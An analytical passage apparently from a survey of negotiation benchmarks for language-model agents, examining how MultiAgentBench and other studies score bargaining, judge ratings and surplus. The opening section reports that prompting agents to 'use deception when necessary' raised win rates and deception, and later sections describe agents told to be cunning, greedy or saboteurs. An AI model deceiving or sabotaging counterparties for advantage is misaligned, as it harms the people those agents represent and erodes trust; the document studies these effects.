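| Use deception when necessary | 32.7% | 83.0% | 62.2% |

The first change shows that an agent is worse off if it cannot negotiate while its rivals can, but not that negotiation is good for the players as a group, since only one can win whether or not they negotiate.

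The largest increase in win rate, from 22.2% (36 wins) to 32.7% (53 wins), came from telling the agent to use deception when necessary. This is reasonable but not strong evidence that the prompt helped. An increase this large would be unlikely by chance if the researchers had tried only one change (p = 0.017), but they tried five, and the result would not pass a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

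The agent that asked for troops won 50 games, only three fewer than the deceptive agent, and kept its agreements about as often as the unmodified agent did. Asking more of others seems to have helped about as much as misleading them, so these results don't show that deception is the best strategy.

The deceptive prompt also raised deception between agents by about 62 percentage points, but lowered the share of agreements kept by only 8 points. Much of the deception was therefore probably persuasion under false pretences rather than broken promises. Part of the rise may come from how deception was measured. A model judge looks for it with the help of the agent's private reasoning, where an agent told to deceive may describe its plans as deceptive more openly.

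The benefit also depends on what the other players do. If all four received the same prompt, their average win rate could not exceed 25%, and they might learn to distrust every offer.

### Who kept the deal, and who gained from breaking it?

O'Neill and colleagues describe one game in which Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue, formed alliances with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support to recover, and betrayed Blue before winning. The win rate counts this game as one win for Yellow and one loss for each of the others, and does not record Blue's help, which may have been decisive.

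Measuring the share of agreements each player keeps fills part of this gap, but it gives every agreement equal weight. A player that keeps nine promises to share information and wins the game by breaking one promise not to attack scores 90%, while a player that forgets two minor promises out of ten and gains nothing scores 80%. A player may also break a promise through bad luck rather than treachery, for example by not sending promised troops because a rival has already conquered the territory they were meant for.

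The published averages do not show who gained from broken promises either. Agents with the deceptive prompt won more and kept fewer agreements, but the extra wins may have come from making better deals rather than from breaking them. To find out, researchers could save the game just before an agent breaks an agreement and continue it many times from that point, forcing the agent to keep the agreement in half of the runs. The difference in each player's chance of winning between the two sets of runs would show how much breaking the agreement helped the agent and hurt its partner.

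## How MultiAgentBench scores bargaining

MultiAgentBench uses a model judge to score its bargaining tasks because a negotiation, unlike a game of Werewolf, usually doesn't end with a winner. The judge rates how well each side negotiated, and the benchmark converts these ratings into a task score of up to 100.

### The task

Each case has two sellers, two buyers and one product. Zhu and colleagues chose the 100 products at random, and they cover 78 categories, including handbags, baby gifts and hand tools. Prices range from $5.80 to $149.99. The average is $30.71, and half of the products cost between $13.87 and $35.74.

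The agents can take six actions:

- offer a price, with a reason if they wish
- reject an offer and make a counteroffer
- accept an offer, which closes the deal
- provide information, such as a comparison with similar products
- ask about the other party's intentions
- end the talks without a deal.

Each agent's profile sets its personality traits, negotiating style and priorities. A buyer may care about price, delivery time, quality or flexible service. A seller may want to clear its stock, protect its brand, win repeat customers or sell in bulk. Some agents can agree to discounts of 10%, 15% or 20%, while others have strict terms.

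Zhu and colleagues print one of the strategies that GPT models wrote from these profiles. In it, a buyer has an initial budget of $12 and should build trust, open with a slightly low offer, and ask the sellers for several combinations of price and quality. The buyer may go "slightly beyond 12" if the quality is worth it.

The five tested models presumably all received the same strategies, so another model had already done much of the strategic planning before their first offers. This may be one reason their scores are so close.

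### A banner for $14.99

Zhu and colleagues also print a summary of one negotiation between GPT-4o-mini agents. The product is a camping-themed banner for a child's first birthday, listed at $14.99 and rated 4.8 out of 5 by customers. According to the summary:

- Agent 1 offered a 10% discount, then various bundles, and finally the banner with extra decorations for $20.
- Agent 2 offered a 10% discount and better terms for larger orders.
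- Agent 3 offered $12. It was also interested in the $20 bundle, and in buying 20 to 29 banners at 17% off with free priority shipping.
- Agent 4 asked for the best price that would still ensure "premium features and scalability".

Nobody accepted an offer, and the summary rates the likelihood of an agreement as medium.

The agents had been close to a deal. A 10% discount brings the price to $13.49, $1.49 more than Agent 3's offer, and they could have split the difference. Instead they discussed a bundle for $20 and a bulk order that would cost at least $249. Neither makes much sense for a buyer who wants to spend about $12 on a banner for one birthday party.

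The summary also lists Agent 1 as a buyer, probably by mistake, since Agent 1 spent the negotiation offering discounts. *UniACE*, which ran the same tasks on its own harness and kept the original roles, treats Agents 1 and 2 as the sellers and Agents 3 and 4 as the buyers.

The mislabelling matters because the judge rates buyers and sellers separately. MARBLE summarises the agents' results before the evaluation, so the judge may receive a summary like this one. If it relies on the labels, it could credit the buyers with a seller's discounts. MASEval's documentation does not describe how the evaluator distinguishes buyers from sellers.

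Zhu and colleagues cite this negotiation as an example of "internal friction", comparable to the suspicion among villagers in Werewolf. But the summary contains no sign of distrust. The agents made offers and showed interest in each other's proposals but did not close a deal.

### From six ratings to one number

The judge gives each side a rating from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- Effectiveness of strategies: whether the agents used well-reasoned strategies that fit their goals, with relevant arguments.
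- Progress and outcome: whether the talks moved towards an agreement, and whether the outcome was balanced or realistic.
- Interaction dynamics: whether the agents were constructive, focused on their goals and responsive to each other.

Zhu and colleagues do not print the judge's prompt, but *UniACE* prints its own version, in which 5 means excellent, 4 good, 3 average, 2 below average and 1 poor. The judge gives three ratings to the two sellers together and three to the two buyers together, and each side's overall rating is the simple average of its three.

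The two buyers therefore share a rating even though they may be rivals. If one negotiates skilfully and the other asks a single question, as Agent 4 did, the rating combines both performances.

The task score follows from the two sides' ratings:

task score = 20 × (buyer rating + seller rating) / 2

For GPT-4o-mini, this is 20 × (3.578 + 3.869) / 2 = 74.47. The formula reproduces the published scores of all five models exactly.

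| Model | Buyers | Sellers | Average rating | Task score | Rating stretched to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.578 | 3.869 | 3.72 | 74.47 | 68.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.519 | 3.796 | 3.66 | 73.15 | 66.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.573 | 3.708 | 3.64 | 72.81 | 66.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.557 | 3.656 | 3.61 | 72.13 | 65.16 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.535 | 3.632 | 3.58 | 71.67 | 64.59 |

(The last column is a recalculation, not a published result.)

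The paper also reports a "Final Bargaining Score", which is easy to confuse with the task score but averages the ratings for communication and planning. For GPT-4o-mini, it is 3.710. Multiplying this by 20 gives the model's coordination score, 74.20, which happens to be very close to its task score. The two scores differ more for Llama-3.3-70B, which has the second-highest task score for bargaining but the lowest coordination score, 69.56.

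### What a score of 74 means

As in the research tasks, the lowest possible task score is 20. An average rating of 3, the middle of the scale, gives 60. A scale that really ran from 0 to 100 would use a different formula:

stretched score = 25 × (average rating − 1)

This turns the published score of 74.47 into 68.09. Both scores represent the same rating from the judge, between "average" and "good", but the published one makes it look slightly better.

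Zhu and colleagues mark the task scores with a percent sign, but a score of 74.47 is not the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal or the percentage of possible gains that the agents obtained. Talks that end without a deal can still score fairly well. If both sides receive 4 for strategy, 4 for interaction and 1 for progress, the average is 3 and the score is 60. The prompt in *UniACE* is even more lenient. When there is no agreement, it instructs the judge to consider whether each side gave clear and justified reasons, so even the progress rating may be higher than 1.

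Only 2.80 points separate the first-place model from the last, equivalent to 0.14 of a point on the five-point scale. If the judge had given GPT-3.5-turbo one more point on one of the six ratings in every negotiation, its score would have risen by 3.33 points, enough to move it from last place to first.

Zhu and colleagues give no error bars, so it is unclear whether the ranking would hold in a second run. As a rough illustration, suppose that each model negotiated once over each of the 100 products, and that its average ratings for single negotiations had a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest and lowest scores of five equally good models would then differ by at least 0.14 about one time in four. If the ratings varied much less, GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-3.5-turbo would be more credible. The three Llama models' scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so ranking them would require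 very consistent ratings.

### Do models sell better than they buy?

All five models receive higher ratings as sellers than as buyers, by between 0.10 and 0.29 of a point. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models "perform better when negotiating as the Seller rather than the Buyer". They suggest that defending a high price may be easier for models than arguing for a lower one.

The pattern is probably real, because if neither role had an advantage, the gaps for all five models would point in the same direction only about one time in 16. But higher ratings for sellers do not show that the models are better at selling, because the seller's role gives an agent more to say. The banner's sellers could mention its excellent customer rating and offer discounts, bundles and free shipping, and the task description told them to justify the premium price. A buyer mostly has to ask for a lower price in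 different ways. A judge looking for relevant arguments would find more in the sellers' messages, even if the buyers got the better deal.

Llama-3.1-70B received a communication rating of 4.18 as a seller but only 3.03 as a buyer, while its task ratings for the two roles differed by only 0.10. Zhu and colleagues describe a fixed opponent for Werewolf but mention none for bargaining, so the same model apparently wrote the messages on both sides. If so, the gap in communication ratings must come from the roles, the profiles or the judge.

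Agreed prices would show better than ratings whether a model's sellers outperform its buyers. If the sellers do, the prices should be closer to the buyers' limits than to the sellers' minimums. The ratings cannot show which side did better, because both sides of the same deal can receive a 4.

The gap between the roles also affects the ranking. Buyer ratings differ by 0.06 between the best and worst models, while seller ratings differ by 0.24. Ranking the models by seller rating alone gives the same order as the task score. Llama-3.3-70B is second overall despite having the lowest buyer rating of the five. The bargaining score is therefore of very little use for choosing a model to buy things on someone's behalf.

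### Good conduct and good deals

The published criteria contain no formula for price or profit, so a high score does not necessarily mean a good deal. A buyer that discusses the banner's quality thoughtfully, responds to every argument and pays the full $14.99 could easily get a higher rating than one that repeats "$12 is my limit" until a seller gives in.

The second criterion may count against an agent that bargains very well. Zhu and colleagues describe the agents as trying to maximise their individual gains, but the rubric rewards a balanced outcome, and the stated aim of the evaluation is a "fair, efficient, and constructive agreement". In the bicycle example, where the buyer could pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a seller that gets $95 has done an excellent job for its owner, but a judge scoring for balance would prefer $80. The score therefore combines how hard an agent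 pushes for its own side with how fair it is to the other, which a user might want to know separately.

There are still good reasons to use a rubric, partly because price is only one part of many deals. A buyer that pays $20 for the banner and other decorations may be better off than one that pays $12 for the banner alone, depending on what it needs. A seller that wants to clear its stock might reasonably accept a low price for a large order. Comparing these deals by price alone would be misleading, and a judge that knows each agent's priorities can take them into account.

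A rubric can also give credit for refusing a bad deal. If the buyer can pay at most $12 and the seller needs at least $13, both are right to walk away, but a measure based only on completed sales would count that as a failure. The price an agent gets also depends on its opponent, so a buyer that argues well against a stubborn seller may pay more than a careless buyer whose seller gives in immediately. Ratings of the buyers' reasoning could show which one bargained better.

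These advantages depend on the judge detecting such things, and there is little evidence that it does. Zhu and colleagues did not compare its ratings on these three criteria with human ratings. The criteria are also broad, whereas the best judges tested by Peng and colleagues were accurate on narrow yes-or-no questions. For example, "Did the buyer stay within its budget?" would be easier to answer reliably than "Were the buyer's strategies effective?"

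A benchmark could report both rubric scores and prices, but Zhu and colleagues report neither the agreed prices nor the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. According to *UniACE*, the original tasks give the agents a target price and a threshold for walking away. If those thresholds are firm, a program could calculate how much each side gained from a deal. But some appear not to be, since the printed buyer strategy lets the agent exceed its budget by an unspecified amount.

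### The 33.7-point fall

Two of the original models scored much lower at bargaining on the harness in *UniACE*. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 72.1 to 38.4, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 74.5 to 57.7.

Part of the fall could come from a change of scale. The judge in *UniACE* also gives ratings from 1 to 5, but the results are percentages. Two natural ways to convert the ratings are to multiply them by 20, as in the original, or to stretch the scale so that a rating of 1 becomes 0. The published scores are compatible with both. A score below 20 would count against multiplying by 20, but the lowest score on any of the MultiAgentBench tasks is 26.3.

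| | Original rating | *UniACE* rating if multiplied by 20 | *UniACE* rating if stretched to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3.61 | 1.92 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.72 | 2.89 | 3.31 |

Llama-3.1-70B's average rating dropped by 1.69 points, from fairly good to below average. If the conversion was the same as in the original, none of this drop is due to the scale.

If *UniACE* stretched the scale, Llama-3.1-70B's original score of 72.1 would have been 65.2 on the new scale. The change of scale would then account for 7.0 points of the 33.7-point fall, and lower ratings for the other 26.8 (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). The split depends on the order of the calculation. Converting the new rating of 2.54 back to the original scale gives 50.7, so lower ratings would account for 21.4 points and the scale for 12.3. The scale could therefore explain at most a little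 over a third of the fall.

The scale could explain a larger share of GPT-4o-mini's smaller fall. By the same two calculations, it would account for 6.4 to 8.5 of the 16.8 points, or up to half.

However, the scale cannot explain why the gap between the two models grew so much. In the original results, GPT-4o-mini led Llama-3.1-70B by 2.3 points. Stretching the scale would increase this lead to 2.9 points, but in *UniACE* it was 19.3. Something else must have changed either how the models negotiated or how the judge rated them.

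*UniACE* attributes Llama-3.1-70B's fall to the harness, which replaced the original prompts, coordination rules and tool-call format. There is some evidence that the negotiations themselves changed. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 11.7 steps per case and GPT-4o-mini averaged 21.2, so Llama's agents may have stopped before making much progress. But short negotiations can also score well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 with only 15.3 steps.

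*UniACE* also used a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which did not exist when Zhu and colleagues ran the original tests. The judge's prompt includes instructions to be strict and to deduct points for weak strategies, slow progress and unsupported claims. A stricter judge could lower the scores even if the agents negotiated as before. Having Gemini 3 Flash rate the original negotiations with the same prompt would show how much of the fall came from the judge rather than the new harness.

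Four newer models also took the bargaining test in *UniACE*:

| Model | Bargaining score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.4 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 70.3 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.7 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.4 | 11.7 |

These scores span 52.6 points, compared with 2.8 in the original results, so the three criteria can separate models clearly under some conditions. The narrow range in the original results does not prove that the criteria are too vague to be useful. The original models may have been similar, the ready-made strategies may have hidden their differences, or the judge may have given nearly all of them the same ratings.

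Gemini 3 Flash's 11.6-point lead in bargaining should be treated with some caution because the same model was also the judge. A judge may give higher scores to arguments written in its own style. However, Gemini 3 Flash does not always rank itself first. On the coding tasks, which it also judged, it gave itself 46.4 and GPT-5 mini 50.7. Rescoring with a second judge from another developer would show whether the bargaining lead is real.

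Scores from the two harnesses should not be combined into one ranking. A combined ranking would make Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024 that scored 72.81 on the original harness, look like a better negotiator than Qwen3-235B, which scored 70.3 in *UniACE*. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 38.4 in *UniACE*.

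## Scoring a bargain by what each side gains

Economists score a bargain by comparing the deal with the worst terms each side would have accepted. Unlike MultiAgentBench's rubric, this method gives a figure for each side's gain, and it requires only arithmetic instead of a model judge. But the tester has to know both sides' limits. The method also produces several scores, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

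### A sale with one price

Suppose a seller will accept $10 or more for a lamp, and a buyer will pay up to $16. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $6 between them is the surplus. At a price of $12, the seller gains $2 and the buyer gains $4, so the seller gets one third of the surplus and the buyer gets two thirds.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. A sale at any price from $10 to $16 is efficient, because changing the price only moves money from one side to the other. Walking away is inefficient, because both sides would have been better off trading at $12. In a sale like this one, efficiency depends only on whether the two sides trade.

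The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It is easy to misread without knowing each side's limits, because agents are right to walk away when there is no surplus to share.

The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two gains:

Nash product = (price − seller's limit) × (buyer's limit − price)

At $12, the Nash product of the two sides' gains is 2 × 4 = 8. At $13 it reaches its maximum, 3 × 3 = 9, and at $10 or $16 it is 0 because one side gains nothing. The Nash product is high when the gains are both large and even, but it does not show which side gained more, since $12 and $14 both give 8.

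A pair's joint gain and an agent's gain for its owner are separate measures. For example, two buyer agents might each negotiate for ten such lamps. One agrees to pay $15 every time, while the other refuses to pay more than $11 and reaches a deal with four of its ten sellers.

| Buyer agent | Deals | Buyer's gain | Sellers' gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts $15 | 10 | $10 | $50 | $60 |
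| Holds out for $11 | 4 | $20 | $4 | $24 |

The stubborn agent earns twice as much for its owner but wastes $36 of the $60 available. The customer would prefer the stubborn agent, while a company running the marketplace would prefer the other one.

### Two issues and room for a trade

When two sides bargain over more than one issue, reaching a deal is no longer enough to make the outcome efficient. Suppose two firms share a stand at a trade fair and have to divide the floor space and the speaking time. Firm A values all the floor space at 80 points and all the speaking time at 20. Firm B values all the floor space at 20 points and all the speaking time at 80.

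| Deal | A's points | B's points | Joint gain | Nash product | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets half of both | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | No |
| A gets the floor, B the speaking time | 80 | 80 | 160 | 6,400 | Yes |
| A gets the floor and half the speaking time | 90 | 40 | 130 | 3,600 | Yes |
| A gets everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | Yes |

Splitting both issues evenly gives each firm 40 + 10 = 50 points, while trading them gives each firm 80. The even split therefore leaves each firm 30 points short, though it looks fair and cooperative and a model judge might rate it highly.

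The firms split the joint gain equally in each of the first two deals, so the share alone cannot distinguish a clumsy compromise from a clever trade. In the last deal, A's agent gets the best possible score for its side, but the joint gain is as low as in the clumsy compromise. That deal is still Pareto efficient, because any change would leave A worse off. Pareto efficiency therefore does not measure fairness or the size of the joint gain.

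Adding points across parties also assumes that A's points and B's points are worth the same. If B's table went up to 200 points instead of 100, B would have more weight in every joint total. The Nash product avoids this problem because doubling B's points doubles the product for every deal, so the ranking stays the same.

Business schools teach these two skills as creating value and claiming it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests both with cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. It pairs each model with itself, other models and people, and also reports whether the model calculated correctly and whether a judge considered it deceptive.

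### How three benchmarks count gains

Three benchmarks of bargaining between two agents score gains in different ways. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the NegotiationArena platform. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) released another platform, LAMEN. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgoraBench.

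| Benchmark | Main scores | Effect of a failed negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| NegotiationArena | Win rate; average payoff | Ignored in the win rate; counts as 0 when the agents are splitting money |
| LAMEN | Agreement rate; payoff over all games; payoff over agreed games | Counts as 0 over all games; ignored over agreed games |
| AgoraBench | MERIT, a weighted sum of the buyer's share of the surplus, the price reduction and how well the item matches the buyer's wishes | Counts as 0 |

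How a benchmark scores failed negotiations can change which agent looks best. In one NegotiationArena game, two agents have to agree on how to divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail. Bianchi and colleagues told one GPT-4 agent to be cunning and to insult its opponent. It won 82% of the games that had a winner, whereas an agent without this instruction almost never got more than half of the money in the same position. Yet the two agents' average payoffs were nearly the same, at around $49. The cunning agent often got a large share, but some of its games ended without a deal, and the win rate leaves those out. For example, an agent that got $70 in seven games and nothing in three would have won every game that had a winner, but its average payoff would be $49.

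NegotiationArena also includes a sale in which the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60. With GPT-4 as the buyer, the average price was about 41, so the buyer took roughly 19 of the 20 units of surplus. For most pairs of models, the price was below the midpoint of 50. Bianchi and colleagues conclude that models do better as buyers than as sellers, the opposite of what MultiAgentBench's ratings suggested. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the two studies used different models and tasks.

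Prices in NegotiationArena reflect more than bargaining skill, however. In about 20% of its games, GPT-3.5 misread its instructions and treated its production cost of 40 as the exact price it had to sell for, so the buyer's large gain came from the seller's mistake.

LAMEN gives each agent a private table of points and separates issues by how far the parties' interests coincide. Davidson and colleagues use the example of sharing a pizza. If two people are hungry, each slice that one gets is a loss to the other. If both love cheese, they want the same amount of it and only have to discover this. The researchers scale the payoffs from 0 to 1, and the scores are related by a simple formula:

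payoff over all games = agreement rate × payoff over agreed games

With one issue of the cheese kind, three of the models that negotiated against copies of themselves had these results:

| Model | Agreement rate | Payoff over agreed games | Payoff over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58% | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 0.61 | 0.46 |

Claude 2 reached agreement most often, but its deals frequently gave both sides less than they could have had. GPT-4 agreed less often, but its deals were almost perfect. It reached agreement in only 5% of games with two contested issues of unequal importance. None of the six models was good at finding trades. In games that ended in agreement, their payoffs ranged from 0.45 to 0.56, close to the 0.50 that an even split would give.

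How models rank also depends on how agreement is defined. Davidson and colleagues recorded a "soft" agreement when the two agents' private notes matched, and a "hard" one when both had also used a required phrase, so the hard rate partly measures whether a model follows a rule about wording. Claude 2 had the highest soft rate (61%), but GPT-3.5 had the highest hard rate (40%, against 26% for Claude 2).

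LAMEN also shows a limit of testing a model against itself. If the parties have completely opposed interests and each copy plays both sides, the average payoff over agreed games is always 0.50, however well the model bargains, because one copy's gain is the other's loss. MultiAgentBench apparently used the same model for buyers and sellers. If so, even a full record of its prices would mainly show how often a model closes deals and which role it plays better. Finding out which model bargains best requires pairing different models. When Davidson and colleagues did this for a single contested issue, GPT-3.5 averaged 0.61 over agreed games and GPT-4 averaged 0.46.

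These results are for models from 2023 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest, but the scoring problems apply to models of any age.

### Six parties with secret scores

Negotiations with more than two parties allow coalitions, and an agent can gain by satisfying some of the others at the expense of the rest. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023), Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind from an exercise for teaching negotiation. In their base game, one of six parties proposes a construction project and another funds it. The other four include potential beneficiaries, opponents and a group that wants restrictions, such as environmentalists.

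The six parties negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party secretly assigns points to the options, up to a total of 100, and has a minimum score it will accept. A deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimums, including the proposer and the funder, who have vetoes. There are 55 such deals, so a random deal would succeed about 8% of the time. Of these, 12 satisfy all six parties.

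The proposer opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns supporting earlier deals or suggesting new ones, and the proposer makes a final offer. With GPT-4 in every role, 81% of final offers succeeded and 33% satisfied everyone. With GPT-3.5, those figures were 20% and 8%, partly because of poor arithmetic. 19% of the deals that GPT-3.5 agents suggested scored below their own thresholds, compared with 1.4% for GPT-4.

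Besides the success rate, Abdelnabi and colleagues measure how many points an agent's suggested deals would give the agent itself (its own score) and all parties on average (the collective score). The two scores measure self-interest and usefulness to the group separately. A skilled, cooperative agent should begin by proposing deals that give it a high own score, then gradually give up some of its points to raise the collective score.

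The researchers also varied the agents' goals. They describe the value of a deal to an agent as

value = w × own score + sum of (weight × estimated score) over the other parties

The score of another party has to be an estimate because the tables are secret. The weights define three roles:

- Cooperative: the agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's.
- Greedy: it gives its own score far more weight but still wants a deal.
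- Saboteur: it prefers no deal. In one version it also has a chosen victim, whose score has a negative weight.

The models received these roles as ordinary instructions, such as to accommodate others or ignore fairness, and had to work out which deals to propose. GPT-4's suggestions fitted the roles. As a greedy agent, it raised its own score while keeping the collective score fairly high. As a saboteur, it scored high while the collective score was low. The results are evidence of GPT-4's ability, because it had to infer what the other parties wanted, but they don't indicate that it is greedy or hostile without such instructions.

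| Roles (all agents GPT-4) | Successful final offers |
|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% |
| One greedy agent, not the proposer | 57% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% |
| One saboteur, no set victim | 63% |
| One saboteur with a set victim | 58% |

The drop is largest with a greedy proposer, as one would expect, since the proposer has a veto and makes the final offer. In the last two rows, a deal has to satisfy all five other parties, so those figures are not fully comparable with the ones in the first three rows.

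A successful deal may still be a poor one, because it can leave one party below its threshold or be worse for all six parties than another deal that nobody suggested. The success rate does not measure how many more points the agents could have gained.

### What a reproduction confirmed

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated these experiments with more models and confirmed that the difficulty is easy to adjust. GPT-4o mini agents agreed more often when the thresholds were lower or there were fewer parties.

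Most of the findings about roles also held. Greedy agents kept more points for themselves, and a saboteur's chosen victim ended up with fewer. The results gave less support to the claim that such agents harm the group, although Carrasco Pollo and colleagues regard it as verified. With GPT-4o mini, the success rate was 55% when everyone cooperated, but it rose to 80% with one greedy agent, 95% with two and 90% with a saboteur that had no set victim. Each figure comes from 20 games, so the increase from 11 successes to 16 could easily be chance, but the increase from 11 to 19 is less likely to be. The researchers suggest that the other agents may concede earlier when they face a stubborn one.

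They reject the claim that the benchmark offers an objective comparison of models, because the results vary so much between games:

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base game | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

Mistral-Small is far ahead of GPT-4o mini in the base game and far behind it in game 3, so a developer could make either model look better by choosing the game. But Qwen2.5-72B beats GPT-4o mini in all four games in the table, so that comparison does not depend on which game is chosen.

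The last column shows the results of a program in which each party in turn takes the previous deal and improves its own options, one issue at a time in random order, until it reaches its threshold. The program cannot persuade anyone or guess what others want, yet it outperforms GPT-4o mini in every game. Success in these games may therefore depend more on searching through deals systematically than on negotiating well.

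Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found two reasons the comparison between models was unfair. One was the prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues had tried several ways of structuring the agents' reasoning, chosen the one that worked best for GPT-4, and used it for other models too. In the reproduction, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65% depending on the structure, while Qwen2.5-72B's ranged only from 80% to 95%. Qwen was always ahead, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points.

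The other was the measure of how often agents revealed their secret scores. If a model omitted the markers around its public answer, the software sent its private notes to everyone, and the benchmark counted this as a leak. In the new runs, these formatting errors caused most of the apparent leaks. Readers of the original figures might therefore have mistaken weaker models' formatting errors for an inability to keep their scores secret.

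The reproduction also corrected other scoring errors. The original program lowered the proposer's threshold by 10 points, and if the final offer was unreadable, it scored an earlier one instead. Both errors raise the success rate. The GPT-4 figures in the new paper are copied from the original, so comparing them with the figures for the newly tested models mixes results from two scoring programs.

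The games were also less varied than Abdelnabi and colleagues claimed. All five were about construction projects, as were ten new ones that Carrasco Pollo and colleagues generated with the original prompt. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, it produced games about other subjects, including a military budget and a conference.

Finally, they added three measures from the study of social welfare. The utilitarian measure is the sum of all parties' points, the egalitarian measure is the worst-off party's points, and the Nash measure is the product of all the points. Suppose three parties get 90, 90 and 0 points under one deal and 60 each under another. The sum is 180 for both, but the second deal raises the lowest score from 0 to 60 and the product from 0 to 216,000. In the reproduction, the three measures mostly moved together, which suggests that the agents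 were not achieving high totals by sacrificing one party.

This version of the Nash product multiplies the parties' points rather than their gains above their thresholds. A party that gets exactly its threshold of 50 points still contributes a factor of 50, so the product can be high even when that party gains nothing compared with no deal.

### Agents in markets

In a market with many buyers and sellers, the total gain also depends on who trades with whom. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) gives 11 buyers and 11 sellers price limits of $0.75, $1.00 and so on up to $3.25. If the six buyers with the highest limits trade with the six sellers with the lowest at $2.00, the total gain is $7.50, the maximum. If each buyer instead trades with the seller who has the same limit, the agreement rate is perfect, with 11 deals, but no one gains anything.

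*Artificial Institutions* (2026) measured both the total gain and its division in simulated markets with language-model traders:

| Market rules | Surplus achieved, as share of maximum | Buyers' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Call market: traders submit orders and one price clears them | 88.6% | Less than half |
| Continuous double auction: both sides make and accept offers at any time | 71.5% | Less than half |
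| Posted offer: sellers name the prices | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Posted bid: buyers name the prices | 66.2% | 14.3% |
| Bilateral bargaining: traders negotiate in pairs | 56.4% | About half |

The posted-offer and posted-bid markets produced almost the same total gains but divided them in opposite ways. The side that named the prices did badly, because it tended to make offers generous enough for the other side to accept. Bargaining in pairs divided the gains most evenly and produced the lowest total.

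The same agents took part under all five sets of rules. They gave away most of the surplus when they named the prices and received most of it when the other side did. A buyer's share of 83.7% therefore does not mean that the model is good at buying, and results from one market are not enough to call the agents generous or fair.

The division can also shift over time. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) found that in a simulated electricity market where all participants used language models, the sellers' surplus kept rising and the buyers' kept falling. When participants used a simple learning rule that mostly repeated whatever had worked before, sellers also gained, but mainly because more electricity was traded, and buyers' surplus stayed roughly constant. The two cases would have looked alike if only the sellers' gains had been reported.

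A high price reduces total welfare in some markets but not in others. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) compares two cases. In one, total welfare is 260 per period at any price in the relevant range, so a higher price only moves money from customers to firms. In the other, the firms sell different products, and higher prices reduce total welfare. Changing the information given to the pricing agents in this second case cut the loss to between 2% and 6% of the competitive benchmark.

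A poor result may also have little to do with bargaining. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where assistant agents shop for customers, customers' results were closer to the best possible when the assistants received the three best-matching businesses than when they had to search for them, so part of the shortfall was due to search.

Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the market in which agents traded employees' belongings, provides figures from bargaining over real goods. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, the company ran four versions of the market, one of which determined the actual exchanges. In two versions everyone had the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two Anthropic randomly assigned each participant either Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the people with Opus had better things to sell.

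VPN Central reports that Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item as sellers, paid $2.45 less as buyers and completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic counted 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the price differences are around 11% or 12% of the average price.

These differences measure how much each agent claimed, and a better price for one side of a sale is a worse price for the other. The two additional deals may have created gains that a weaker agent would have missed, or someone else's agent might otherwise have made them. Comparing the total gains in the all-Opus and mixed markets would help distinguish these possibilities.

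### When users do not state their preferences

One objection to all these measures is that they need a number for everything a party cares about. Benchmark designers can invent a limit of $16 or a table worth 100 points, but real users seldom know their exact limit, let alone how many dollars a faster delivery is worth to them. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each participant beforehand about what they wanted to sell and at what price. An interview can produce a rough limit, but people may give the price they hope for instead of the worst one they would accept.

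AgoraBench takes another approach and estimates what people care about from their choices. Its MERIT score for a buyer has three parts:

- Consumer surplus: (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)
- Negotiation power: (opening price − price) / (opening price − seller's cost)
- Acquisition ratio: how similar the purchased item is to the one the buyer wanted, according to a model that compares the meanings of their descriptions.

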